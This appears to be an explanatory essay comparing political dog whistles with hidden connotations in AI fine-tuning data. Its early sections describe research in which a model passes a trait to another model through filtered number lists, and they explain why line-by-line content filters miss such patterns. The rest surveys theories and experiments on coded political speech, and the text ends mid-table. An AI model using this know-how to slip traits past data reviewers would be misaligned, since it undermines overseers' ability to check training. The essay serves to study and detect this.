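# Coded political language as a model for hidden connotations in AI fine-tuning data

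## The comparison, and the ideas it rests on

In politics, a dog whistle is a word or phrase that sounds ordinary to most of an audience but carries a further message to some of it. The name comes from the whistle pitched too high for humans to hear. Researchers who train language models, the programs behind chatbots, have found a problem that looks similar. A model can learn a leaning from its training texts even when each text reads as harmless and none states that leaning. Linguists, political scientists and moderators have long studied coded speech, so people who check training data may be able to learn from them.

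### A hymn and a list of numbers

A well-known example comes from the State of the Union speech of January 2003, *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*. Speaking of the homeless, the fatherless and the addicted, Bush (2003) said there was "wonder-working power, in the goodness and idealism and faith of the American people". A few sentences later he asked Congress to pass the Faith-Based Initiative, a plan to give religious charities a larger role in government aid to the needy.

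McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, describes two ways of hearing this line. Most people hear, at worst, a platitude of civil religion. Others associate "wonder-working power" with the worship of Jesus and hear "Christian power". The words come from the refrain of an 1899 hymn by Lewis Jones, in which the power lies in the blood of the Lamb. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote Language Log's *Non-toxic dog whistles?*, had read and listened to Bush's addresses more than once without noticing the hymn, and learned of it only from a colleague's talk.

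People disagree about whether the line was code. Michael Gerson, who wrote it, rejected the idea in remarks that appear in Catholic Exchange's *There Is Power in Religious Language* (2004): "They're not code words. They're our culture." The anthropologist Mendoza-Denton (2023), in *Currents of Innuendo Converge on an American Path to Political Hate*, treats it as a dog whistle. Liberman would reserve that term for messages that a speaker has some reason to be ashamed of. The dispute is about Bush's purpose and the proper use of the label. Both sides accept that the words reminded only some listeners of a hymn.

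This speech can be compared with a dataset that contains no words. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that were plain lists of digits, spaces and basic punctuation, such as "(285, 574, 384, ...)". They then trained the original model, without the instruction about owls, on these lists. When they asked the newly trained model for its favourite animal, it named the owl much more often than before.

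Researchers disagree about how widely this happens. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties the effect to LoRA, a resource-efficient method of further training. A preference for owls is harmless, which makes it convenient to study. The worry is that a tendency to give dangerous advice could spread the same way, unnoticed by a reviewer who sees only lists of numbers.

### Literal meaning and connotation

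"Thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same person, someone who spends little. Their literal meanings are nearly identical, but they differ in connotation, the approval, disapproval or other colouring that a word carries beyond what it refers to. A churchgoer and an atheist would agree that "wonder-working power" refers to a power that works wonders, but only the churchgoer would feel its connotations of warmth and being among friends.

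Some coded expressions do more than colour a statement and carry a second message. Oxford University Press' *Dogwhistles* gives the example of 88, which neo-Nazis use for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. On a sweatshirt, the same number may just be the year the wearer left school. Cloud and colleagues took account of such associations when they replaced the owl-loving model with a badly behaved one in another experiment. They also removed any list that contained one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. This kind of filter depends on somebody already knowing the association and writing it down.

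People usually learn a word's connotations from hearing it used, not from a definition. A child learns that "stingy" is an insult by hearing it in complaints. In the 1950s linguists developed this observation into the distributional hypothesis, which holds that readers can learn some aspects of a word's meaning from the surrounding words alone. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of a reader who does not know the word "difficult". The reader sees it used with steep hills and decisions, remembers seeing "hard" in the same contexts, and concludes that the two words mean much the same. Readers could pick up connotations in the same way, so that a word that often appears beside complaints would start to sound like a complaint itself.

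### How a language model learns from text

A language model in its basic form learns words only from text, while a person can also learn them from a tone of voice or a pointed finger. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly one token each, but a 12-word German sentence in Jurafsky and Martin breaks into 27 tokens.

The model predicts the next token from those before it. Given "So long and thanks for", it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

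Training resembles a guessing game that the textbook traces to the mathematician Claude Shannon. One player guesses a passage word by word, and after each wrong guess the other player reveals the right word. For a model, the correction is calculated from a measure of error. *Large Language Models* (Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual measure, cross-entropy. For a single prediction it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "all", the error is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", to which the model gave a lower probability, the error is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion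 tokens.

When a model trains on enough passages that begin alike but continue differently, its probabilities come to match how often each continuation occurs. Training rewards only good prediction and does not distinguish what a sentence asserts from what tends to accompany it. A model can therefore acquire beliefs, or something that works like them, that no sentence in its training data expresses. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". The sentence is unobjectionable and makes no claim about professors in general, but a model trained on many sentences like it may come to associate professors with men.

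### Fine-tuning, and who does it

Pretraining is the long first round of training, on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and can use the same arithmetic. Each example typically pairs a request with the reply the trainer wants, and training adjusts the model's parameters until replies of that sort become likely.

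Companies that sell access to models have let customers fine-tune them on their own data. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as firms that offered such a service or had announced one. The customer uploads a file, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the resulting model without handling its parameters. Microsoft tells customers that a fine-tuned model is more accurate at their particular task, costs less to run, and can learn from far more examples than would fit into a prompt, the text a user sends with each request.

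OpenAI, which runs the largest of these services, closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs. According to the software company Tessl (2026), business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public.

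Customers supply some fine-tuning data, but developers also routinely fine-tune their own models, often on text that an earlier model wrote. Cloud and colleagues are mainly concerned with this practice. A developer who trains a new model on an old one's output may pass on a trait that nobody intended to teach. The comparison with politics is a little weaker here, because people ordinarily use dog whistles deliberately.

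### What a content filter does

A company that trains on strangers' data usually has far too much of it for people to read, so it checks the data with a content filter, a program that labels text as acceptable or harmful. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes one example. Before training begins, the service scans the customer's file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories.

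The messages partly show how the checking works. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a customer's question on Microsoft's help forum, reproduces one that reports "violence (70)" and identifies the offending lines by number, so the filter had assessed lines individually. Ayala's organisation could not simply delete those lines because it needed them to build a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories.

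Filters in research often work the same way. Cloud and colleagues ran a version of the owl experiment that used short computer programs instead of numbers. They showed a language model one program at a time and asked it to answer 1 if the program made any reference to owls, however subtle, and 0 if it didn't.

Judging texts one at a time makes the work easy to divide among many machines and lets a rejected customer find out which lines to fix. But it can miss a pattern that exists only across the whole file. A filter would be right to pass "The professor said that he" each of the thousand times it appears, but nothing in the process counts how often the professor is a man.

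Some checks look beyond single lines. OpenAI's rejection notice, which a customer copied into the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked*, gives two grounds: the file contains "too many examples" that break OpenAI's rules, and it attempts to create forbidden outputs. The customer had already run the entries through OpenAI's own moderation model at a very strict setting, and it had flagged none of them. The notice does not explain what decided the rejection. Microsoft tests the model again after training, in simulated conversations, and blocks its release if it gives harmful replies too often. That test uses the same categories of harm as the data scan, and none of them covers a new fondness for owls.

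### The argument in four premises

The case for using political language to learn about training data is an argument from analogy. It is only as good as the similarities between the two that matter for detection. It has four premises, and the last draws on the other three.

1. *A coded word has two audiences, and one of them misses the second meaning.* Bush's line fits this description if most viewers heard no hymn, which is a question for surveys and experiments. There is also a doubt about whether the description suits dog whistles in general. Language Log suggests that in current usage outsiders often understand the second meaning perfectly well, and that the speaker relies on being able to deny it. If so, secrecy matters less than the comparison needs it to.

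2. *The second meaning comes from patterns of use.* Churchgoers did not look up "wonder-working power" in a glossary; they had sung it. The premise matters because patterns of use are also what next-token training picks up, so that a connotation might form in a model much as it forms in a congregation. The number 88 is a harder case, since one sentence of explanation is enough to teach it to anybody.

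3. *A filter stands to a model as the unaware listener stands to the in-group.* The linguist went through the speech and found nothing unusual in it, while the churchgoer heard a hymn. A filter goes through the dataset and finds nothing to reject, while the model trains on the same examples and comes away with an association. The obvious pressure point is where the extra knowledge comes from. The churchgoer brought the hymn along to the speech. A model may bring something comparable from its earlier training, or it may pick up the association from the dataset itself, and those two possibilities call for different kinds of search.

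4. *So what people know about detecting coded speech should help them to detect such data.* This follows only if the likenesses hold at the points on which detection depends. It also takes for granted that people are reasonably good at detecting coded speech in the first place. And their methods would have to survive a change of setting, because a moderator with a suspicious phrase can look up who wrote it and see how others replied, whereas someone checking a dataset may have only the file and the model that came out of it.

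## Dog whistles: how one phrase carries two messages

The comparison with training data assumes that a coded word has two audiences, one of which misses the second meaning. American political journalists began calling such words dog whistles in the 1980s. *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2018) traces the earliest known use to Richard Morin of the *Washington Post*, who was writing about opinion polls in 1988. He described an unintended effect in which small changes to a question's wording sometimes changed the answers a great deal, because respondents heard something in it that the researchers did not. The term later came to mean mainly deliberate manipulation by politicians, but unintended dog whistles still occur, and a good account has to cover them too.

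### What counts as a dog whistle

Saul starts from the linguist Kimberly Witten's definition, in which a speaker who uses a dog whistle deliberately designs an utterance to have two plausible interpretations. One is a private message for part of the audience, hidden so well that the general audience is "unaware of the existence of the second, coded interpretation". The definition isn't limited to politics. While rewatching Bugs Bunny cartoons with a small son, Saul found a reference to *Last Tango in Paris* that the makers had meant for parents.

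Quaranto (2022), in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, leaves the speaker's intention out of the definition and describes a wider class, corresponding to coded words in general. Some hearers get a message that others miss, and the others do not notice that there is a code. The effect also recurs when different people use the same expression on different occasions. Much of this speech is harmless. For example, some American hospitals page "Dr. Strong" to call security to a combative patient, and visitors assume that somebody needs a doctor.

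Dog whistles are closely related to secret codes and insinuations. People who overhear Pig Latin cannot follow it, but they know they are hearing a code. An insinuation need not sound like code, but it usually works on only one occasion. Praising only an applicant's handwriting in a job reference insinuates that the applicant is no good, but the same praise on a birthday card insinuates nothing. The line between dog whistles and insinuations is not sharp. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, whose work Saul discusses, treats one of George W. Bush's best-known dog whistles as a model case of insinuation, because he wanted some hearers to recognise a message that he did not have to own up to.

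Unlike a dog whistle, a slur has no innocent reading. When Donald Trump swore at protesting American football players in 2017, Hillary Clinton called it a dog whistle. It was not one by Quaranto's definition, because everybody heard the same insult.

### Overt and covert, intentional and unintentional

Witten's definition covers only one of the four kinds of dog whistle that Saul distinguishes. Saul sorts them by whether the target hearers know they are getting a message and whether the speaker means to send one. A whistle is overt if the target hearers know, and covert if the words or pictures influence them without their noticing. "Overt" is a slightly confusing name for something that most of the audience misses, and in a later piece for Oxford University Press, Saul uses the clearer term "overt code".

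| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| **Overt** | George W. Bush declares his opposition to the *Dred Scott* decision | A puzzled opponent declares the same thing |
| **Covert** | George H. W. Bush's campaign advertises the crimes of Willie Horton | News programmes replay the advertisement |

In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court held that no black person could be a citizen of the United States. George W. Bush made a point of opposing this decision, which baffled viewers who assumed any modern politician would. But opponents of abortion often cited *Dred Scott* as a bad ruling that had needed overturning, like *Roe v. Wade*, which established a right to abortion, so they heard Bush take their side. Saul then imagines a left-wing rival who does not know about this comparison. Worried about seeming to support slavery, the rival also denounces *Dred Scott*, and so gives anti-abortion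 voters the false message that the rival is on their side.

The covert examples come from the 1988 presidential election. George H. W. Bush's campaign attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, with an advertisement about Willie Horton, a convict who had assaulted a couple while on leave from prison. The words did not mention race, but a photograph showed that Horton was black. Saul, drawing on research by the political scientist Tali Mendelberg, argues that the advertisement led viewers' existing racial attitudes to influence their vote without their realising it. The campaign showed it only briefly and in a small area. Most people saw it when reporters replayed it in stories about crime or negative campaigning, and Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles".

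There may be some covert whistles that nobody designed. Saul relays a suggestion that the word "crafty" in sports commentary may hint that a player is white, without any commentator having planned it. Of all the examples, this one is closest to a developer training a new model on an old one's output and unintentionally passing on a trait.

Philosophers disagree about whether overt and covert whistles are the same sort of thing. Saul gives two reasons for doubt. First, an overt whistle conveys something one could write down, such as "I oppose abortion", while a covert one only brings attitudes to the surface. Second, the two succeed under opposite conditions. Bush's remark about *Dred Scott* worked if its targets recognised what he was doing, whereas the Horton advertisement worked only if its targets did not. Saul therefore classes intentional covert whistles with deception, as "covert perlocutionary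 acts". A perlocutionary act consists in having an effect on people, such as frightening or amusing them, and a covert one fails if they recognise the effect as intended.

The *Introduction* to a journal's special issue on dog whistles outlines an argument by Luca Rappuoli, who accepts the division between overt and covert whistles but thinks Saul has not explained it. He argues that both kinds work through beliefs hearers already have, which they are aware of with an overt whistle but cannot consciously access with a covert one. This would also explain why people tend to stop drawing the intended conclusion once someone makes them aware of the belief behind it.

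Rappuoli's proposal is neat, but it leaves a difference that matters for detection. A churchgoer can tell a researcher what "wonder-working power" means, but a voter influenced by the Horton advertisement would probably say it was about crime. To find a covert whistle, a researcher would have to look at what people do after hearing it, because asking them what they heard would reveal very little.

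### Where the second meaning comes from

"Inner city" refers to the central districts of a city, but in American politics it also makes many people think of black residents. Theorists disagree about where this association comes from.

The philosopher Jason Stanley holds that the hidden message is part of the word's meaning. If the news repeatedly shows pictures of black Americans while talking about "welfare", the association eventually becomes part of what "welfare" means, much as "dog" came to mean dogs. Stanley calls the added meaning not-at-issue content, which is information that a sentence conveys without putting it up for discussion. Someone who says "my wife and I like to do that" is talking about a pastime, but listeners also accept that the speaker has a wife. This account fits covert dog whistles well, because people rarely notice such background information and find it awkward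 to challenge.

The main objection to Stanley's view is that it makes the second meaning too rigid. On his view, that meaning comes with every use of the word and a speaker cannot cancel it. Saul asks readers to imagine a black speaker who tells a left-wing black audience that her mother was on welfare while taking the engineering degree that got the family out of poverty. Nobody in that audience would hear a suggestion that black people are lazy. The phrase "inner-city residents, most of whom are white" doesn't sound odd either. It is also hard to see how so many otherwise fluent speakers could miss a conventional meaning.

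Justin Khoo, another philosopher, thinks that "inner city" has only its ordinary meaning and that hearers infer the rest. Suppose a politician says that a programme will help the inner city. A hearer who already believes that most people there are poor and black will conclude that the programme will help poor black people. A hearer without that belief won't, which explains why only part of the audience gets the message. Khoo supports this with a linguistic test that Quaranto describes. If "inner city" had a separate racial sense, there should be a sensible way to read "Smith is an inner city pastor who lives and works in the suburbs", but to most English speakers it sounds like a contradiction.

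Synonyms are a problem for Khoo's account. If the conclusion depends on what hearers believe about a place or a programme, any other name for it should have the same effect. But in surveys that Quaranto cites, Americans' support for more "assistance for the poor" was on average 39 percentage points higher than for "welfare". Khoo replies that a rational person can believe something about a thing under one description and not under another. That may be so, but it does not explain why people react to the description "welfare" in particular.

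#### The speaker's identity, as a game

The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready still explain the second message as an inference, but one about the speaker. Hearers associate ways of talking with types of people, or "personas". Someone who knows that evangelicals talk about "wonder-working power" hears Bush use the phrase and concludes that he is an evangelical. Another phrase with the same literal meaning might not be associated with any particular persona, so synonyms are no longer a problem for the inference account.

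Henderson and McCready model this as a signalling game, which the *Introduction* sketches. The speaker chooses a message, and listeners use it to revise their estimate of who the speaker is. The payoff depends on how much listeners learn about the speaker's persona and how much they like the personas the message leaves open.

Some made-up numbers show how a dog whistle can be the best choice. Suppose that all listeners start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the speaker is an evangelical. The churchgoers among them expect an evangelical to use the phrase in nine speeches out of a hundred, and any other politician to use it in one. When they hear it, Bayes' rule takes their estimate to

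0.2 × 0.09 / (0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69.

The remaining listeners have no idea who uses the phrase, so their estimate stays at 0.2. Let churchgoers be 30% of the audience and value an evangelical speaker at +1, while everyone else values one at −1. Leaving aside the reward for being informative, the speaker's average payoff is

- for the coded phrase, 0.3 × 0.69 − 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.07;
- for a phrase with no religious echo, 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.08;
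- for an open declaration of faith, which convinces everybody, 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

The coded phrase does best because it changes the minds only of people who welcome the news.

Quaranto objects that the model relies on the associations without explaining how they arise. Millions of people in different places connect the same phrase with the same persona, which can hardly be a coincidence. They can't all have learned the connection by keeping track of who says what, because many Americans connect "law and order" with racism although they have never heard an open racist use the phrase.

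#### Designing an utterance for its audience

Another group of accounts builds on work by the psychologist Herbert Clark, who studied how speakers shape what they say for particular listeners. Quaranto retells an example of what Clark calls disguisement. Alan and Barbara privately call Beethoven "Louis" as a joke. They plan to go to a Beethoven concert on the same evening that a man named Louis Levesque is giving a lecture. Alan asks Barbara, "Do you have ten dollars for your Louis ticket?" Barbara thinks of the concert, while Oscar, who is listening, thinks of the lecture and has no reason to suspect that he has misunderstood.

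Hiding a second message in a phrase depends on common ground, the things that people know they both know. Alan and Barbara have it because they are friends, but a politician cannot befriend a million viewers. Clark also allows for common ground between strangers who belong to the same community, such as lawyers who share a jargon or, presumably, churchgoers who share a hymn. According to the *Introduction*, Maurizio Mascitti applies this idea to politics, describing a dog whistle as an utterance that turns part of the audience from participants in the conversation into bystanders without letting them know.

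Unlike the others, this account explains what the general audience might resent: Bush appeared to be addressing the whole nation while saying something to only part of it. Its weakness is that audience design requires someone to design the message, and pollsters and sports commentators can produce the effect without anyone doing so.

#### Two practices for one expression

Quaranto explains coded words through the community's habits. On this account, a coded word needs two established practices that use the same expression, one known to every competent speaker and the other only to some. The two practices convey different messages, but people can engage in either on the same sort of occasion.

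"Law and order" is commonly understood as a phrase about public safety, but people have also long used it to oppose black Americans' demands. This use runs from the years after the Civil War to Richard Nixon's 1968 campaign, when he used it against civil rights protesters. When Trump called himself the law and order candidate in 2016, the phrase could send a racial message because earlier speakers had established that use.

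Quaranto tests the conditions by removing them one at a time. "Title" has an ordinary use and a specialised legal one, but people seldom have reason to use both in the same conversation, so it rarely works as code. An American who tries to send a racial message with "states' rights" will fail in front of a British audience that has never met the racial use. If everyone in the audience knows the second use, the speaker cannot hide it from anyone. Someone who misremembers which word is coded and says "Social Security" instead of "welfare" sends no coded message, even if they want to. The speaker's intention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sending a coded message.

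Quaranto's account explains only codes that already exist, and Quaranto acknowledges that it does not cover how somebody first coins a dog whistle. It also describes the community more than the individual hearer, leaving open how the hearer gets from the phrase to the message.

### Two hard cases

A first-time candidate might find "law and order" in a party handout and repeat it without knowing its history. Quaranto's account fits this case directly, because the candidate takes part in a practice without knowing that it exists, and hearers who do know it get the message. Stanley and Khoo can also explain it, since neither a word's meaning nor a hearer's beliefs depend on what the candidate has in mind. Henderson and McCready can explain why hearers assign the candidate a persona, but the speaker's half of their game does not apply, because the candidate is not weighing payoffs. Audience design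 has the most trouble, because its defenders would have to say that hearers mistakenly credit the candidate with a plan.

Whether the candidate is to blame is a separate question. Saul considers treating the people who first planted the association as the real speakers, but rejects the idea because it would let people who repeat the phrase off too lightly. Quaranto thinks one can acknowledge the role of past speakers and still hold the candidate responsible, for instance for keeping the practice going or for not finding out what the phrase conveys. Politicians have a stronger duty than other people to find this out.

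Now suppose that the candidate replaces "welfare" with "assistance for the poor" and the effect disappears. This is a problem for Khoo, but not for Stanley, who ties the association to the word itself, or for Henderson and McCready. Audience design can explain it if the common ground includes knowledge of how a group talks. Quaranto would say that "assistance for the poor" has no second practice, but this reasoning is circular if the only evidence for a practice is the effect it is supposed to explain. For "law and order", the historical record provides separate evidence, and any other suspected dog whistle would need something similar.

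Quaranto's account does best on these tests, but it does not have to replace the others. Shared practices can explain why so many people have the same association, and an inference about the speaker or the topic can explain what each person does with it. This supports the premise that second meanings come from patterns of use, though Quaranto points out that people can also learn a coded use from a history book or someone's explanation, as with the number 88.

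### Deniability

Coded words are useful to politicians largely because politicians can deny the hidden meaning. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual defence, in which the speaker claims to have intended only the literal meaning. On Quaranto's account, this works because the utterance fits two practices, so the speaker can claim to have been engaged in the innocent one. Someone who speaks Pig Latin cannot do this, because Pig Latin has no innocent use.

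A hearer who sees through the defence still has trouble proving it false. A recording doesn't help, because the words are the same whichever meaning the speaker intended, and other people can only infer that intention. Some speakers do use such phrases unwittingly, so any particular denial might be true. The churchgoers in the numerical example ended up 69% sure that the speaker was an evangelical, which may be enough to win their votes but would not prove it to a sceptic.

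Covert whistles give an accuser even less evidence, because they contain no second statement to quote. When the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the Horton advertisement racist, mainstream commentators ridiculed the idea and accused him of "playing the race card".

Speakers differ in how easily they can deny a coded message. Quaranto notes that what people know about a speaker's opinions can make a denial hopeless. At the other extreme, the magicians Penn and Teller use code on television to tell guests how the guests did their tricks. Viewers can easily look up what the code means, but hardly anyone accuses the pair of giving away secrets.

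Courts do not always accept the innocent reading either. Austrian Nazis post pictures of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite food, on his birthday. According to Oxford University Press, the custom is so well established that a policeman was sentenced to prison for taking part. A picture of dumplings alone proves nothing, so the case must have rested on circumstances such as the date and the custom.

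Some theorists think deniability matters more than secrecy. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, argues that deniability is what dog whistles have in common with other manipulative devices, and that it helps explain why such speech has become more common. One of these devices is the racial figleaf, a remark such as "I'm not a racist, but" that provides cover for a racist one. Figleaves don't hide a message, and if Language Log is right about current usage, many dog whistles don't either.

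### The life cycle of a dog whistle

A phrase's hidden meaning can escape outsiders at one time and be common knowledge ten years later. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* (Sayeed, Breitholtz and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes an idealised life cycle with a rise and a decline. It examines how the phrase's usefulness at each point depends on who uses it, what they hope to gain and how easily they can deny the controversial meaning.

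Two of their measures, sensitivity and specificity, are also used in medicine. A sensitive test detects most people who have a disease, and a specific test returns a negative result for most people who do not. For a dog whistle, sensitivity is the share of intended hearers who get the second message, and specificity is the share of everyone else who miss it. The following figures are invented and describe an audience of 200 intended hearers and 800 others.

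| Stage | Sensitivity | Specificity | Intended hearers who get it | Others who notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 0.10 | 0.99 | 20 | 8 |
| Useful period | 0.75 | 0.95 | 150 | 40 |
| Exposure | 0.95 | 0.40 | 190 | 480 |

A new dog whistle is safe but has little effect, because hardly anyone knows its second meaning. It becomes more useful as that meaning spreads faster among the intended hearers than among everyone else. Eventually opponents or journalists notice and explain it in public. Sensitivity may then be higher than ever, since the explanation also reaches intended hearers who didn't know the second meaning, but specificity collapses. Sayeed and colleagues consider "hostile" out-groups separately. Even many outsiders who notice the second meaning but don't care are little threat to a politician, while a single outsider who runs a newspaper might be a serious one.

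When a coded phrase stops working, its users can replace it. Lee Atwater, the strategist behind the Horton advertisement, described a series of these replacements in remarks that Saul reproduces. He said that in 1954 a politician could use a racial slur openly. By 1968 that backfired, so politicians talked about "states' rights" and forced busing, the policy of taking children to schools outside their neighbourhood to end segregation. Later they talked about tax cuts, an even more abstract subject.

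However, a phrase can stay in use after its second meaning is exposed. Quaranto records that in 1968 a committee monitoring the fairness of American campaigns was already warning that "law and order" was a racial code word. Trump was still using the phrase in 2020. Such a phrase may last because most voters like its literal meaning. The three stages are best read as a simple baseline that real phrases depart from.

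### Watching words change in Sweden

To follow a real word through such a cycle, researchers need years of text from more than one community. A group in Gothenburg used two Swedish discussion forums. Flashback is known for tolerating racist discussion and has a strong anti-immigrant undercurrent. Familjeliv ("family life") is mostly about parenthood and everyday matters. Boholm and Sayeed (2023), in *Political dogwhistles and community divergence in semantic change*, found that the meanings of dog whistles changed at different rates on the two forums. Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Who leads?*, then asked whether changes on one forum follow changes on the other.

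Researchers studied three Swedish dog whistles. *Återvandring*, "re-migration", literally refers to immigrants choosing to return home, but insiders use it to mean deportation. Insiders use *berika*, "enrich", to mean crime and destruction, sarcastically echoing the claim that immigrants enrich a country. *Globalist* has several hidden meanings, one of which is an antisemitic reference to Jews.

The second meanings came from a survey in which 900 Swedes read sentences containing possible dog whistles and replaced each one with other words, keeping the sense of the sentence. Some people wrote a literal equivalent and others wrote the coded one. Boholm and colleagues then used a language model that converts a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. For every quarter from 2010 to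 2024, and for each forum, the researchers averaged the arrows of all the sentences that contained the word. They compared the result with the average arrow for the coded replacements, and defined the word's intensity as

intensity = 1 − θ/π,

where θ is the angle between the two arrows in radians. Intensity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. It rises when people on a forum start to write about "re-migration" in the way that people write about deportation. The method relies on the second meaning leaving traces in the sentences around the word, which are also the material that a language model learns from.

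Finally, the researchers tested whether past changes on one forum helped predict changes on the other, beyond what the second forum's own past predicted. For "enrich" and "re-migration", changes on Flashback predicted changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later. Changes on Familjeliv did not predict changes on Flashback for any of the words. For "globalist", changes on Flashback did not predict changes on Familjeliv either. Boholm and colleagues suggest that people on Familjeliv may already have been avoiding the word because of its link to antisemitic conspiracy theories.

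The result agrees with an earlier study by Mathilda Åkerlund, who followed the related phrase "culture enricher" across the Swedish web over two decades and found that Flashback acted as a gateway between the far right and the mainstream. But there is little data from Familjeliv. "Re-migration" appeared there only 289 times in the whole period, and "globalist" only 122 times, compared with 31,672 times on Flashback. In some three-month periods nobody used these words, so the researchers filled the gaps with estimates. The evidence is firmest for "enrich", which appeared 1,134 times with hardly any gaps.

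Prediction also does not prove influence. Both forums may have been reacting to the same news or to more extreme websites, and Flashback may have reacted faster. The measure probably cannot distinguish people who use a coded word from people who complain about it. A parent who writes that "re-migration" is just a nice name for deportation would also raise the measured intensity. These uses belong at opposite ends of a dog whistle's life cycle, because insiders' use helps it spread and a critic's explanation helps expose it.

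## Do coded appeals work, and does exposing them help?

A critic who explains a coded phrase in public usually hopes to weaken its effect. In *The Race Card*, Mendelberg (2001) made the best-known case that this works. She argued that coded racial appeals win over white American voters only as long as the voters do not notice that the appeals are racial. The evidence is much stronger for her claim that coded appeals move people than for her claim that exposure stops them from working.

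### The Horton campaign

Mendelberg calls an appeal explicit if it uses racial words, such as "blacks", to express hostility or stereotypes, and implicit if it conveys the same message without them. In her theory, many white voters believe that racism is wrong but also resent black Americans' claims on public money or accept stereotypes about them. An explicit appeal fails because it reminds these voters of their belief in equality, while an implicit one can bring out the resentment without that reminder.

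Her main example is the use of Willie Horton's crimes in the 1988 presidential campaign. George H. W. Bush's support rose sharply from June, when he first told the story. Jesse Jackson made his accusation of racism on 21 October, and most commentators dismissed it. Bush's ratings nevertheless soon began to fall steeply, though he still won the election.

Journalists had produced hundreds of pieces about Horton before Jackson spoke, 19 weeks into a 22-week campaign, and according to Mendelberg none of them noted the racial side of the story. This counts against the assumption that people are good at detecting coded speech.

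It is harder to tell whether exposure caused Bush's fall. Mendelberg sorted 900 white respondents to a national survey by interview date and found that racial attitudes affected their views of the candidates least in the final phase. But Tokeshi and Mendelberg later acknowledged in *Countering Implicit Appeals* (2015) that reporters, who had already been showing Horton's race, also began mentioning it at the same time. That change may have mattered more than Jackson's accusation.

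### What the experiments measure

Experimenters can control what people see. In studies of coded political language, they mostly look for racial priming, which happens when a message increases the influence of racial attitudes on a political opinion. They typically measure those attitudes by asking people whether they agree, for example, that black people would be as well off as whites if they tried harder.

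*Racial Priming Revived*, Mendelberg's review of the field, describes a simple 2005 experiment by the political scientists Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley. They telephoned 290 white adults across the United States and asked whether the government should spend more on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes to prevent crime. For a random half, they changed "violent criminals" to "violent inner-city criminals". Racial attitudes predicted a preference for prisons only in that half, where they mattered more than fear of crime, party or ideology.

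Another political scientist, Ismail White, varied the wording of a newspaper story about politicians who wanted to fund food stamps. Different versions described the recipients as inner-city families, as poor, as working Americans, or as black and Hispanic. Among the 181 white participants, racial attitudes influenced opinions about food stamps only when the story said "inner city", and not when it used the milder word "poor" or mentioned race openly.

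Pictures can have a larger effect. Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and Ismail White showed some people a made-up advertisement in which George W. Bush attacked wasteful government spending. Racial resentment had no significant effect on candidate preference among people who saw no advertisement, but it had a 62-point effect among those who saw the criticism accompanied by images of black people.

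A coded appeal can also do a lot without changing the average opinion. In Tokeshi and Mendelberg's experiments, white participants read about a politician whose rival attacked him for pardoning a criminal. A photograph showed the criminal as either black or white. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the two politicians, and the researchers calculated the attacked politician's lead on a scale from −1 to 1. According to their statistical model, when the attacked politician was white, showing a black criminal instead of a white one changed his lead by

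0.25 − 0.38*r*,

where *r* is the participant's racial resentment, from 0 to 1. The least resentful participants moved towards the politician by 0.25, perhaps because they disliked the attack, and the most resentful moved away by 0.13. The change is zero when *r* is about 0.66. Roughly a third of participants scored that high, so the picture cost the politician support only among them. Somebody who looked only at the average rating might have concluded that the attack had failed.

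### One hymn, two audiences

Most of these experiments do not compare people who know a code with people who don't. The political scientist Bethany Albertson made this comparison with "wonder-working power", the phrase from George W. Bush's 2003 address. In Informed Comment (2020), Albertson concludes that Bush used religious dog whistles quite effectively.

Participants watched a video of a fictional candidate for Congress who praised Americans' charity. Depending on the version, the last sentence was neutral, contained the hymn's phrase or was openly religious. One sample was made up of Pentecostals, members of a Protestant movement whose churches often sing the hymn, and the other was a cross-section of the public. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, given by Pentecostals who knew the phrase and by members of the public who did not.

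| | Neutral | Coded | Openly religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals: first impression | 3.47 | 3.94 | 3.73 |
| Pentecostals: likelihood of voting for him | 3.27 | 3.51 | 3.42 |
| General public: first impression | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.44 |
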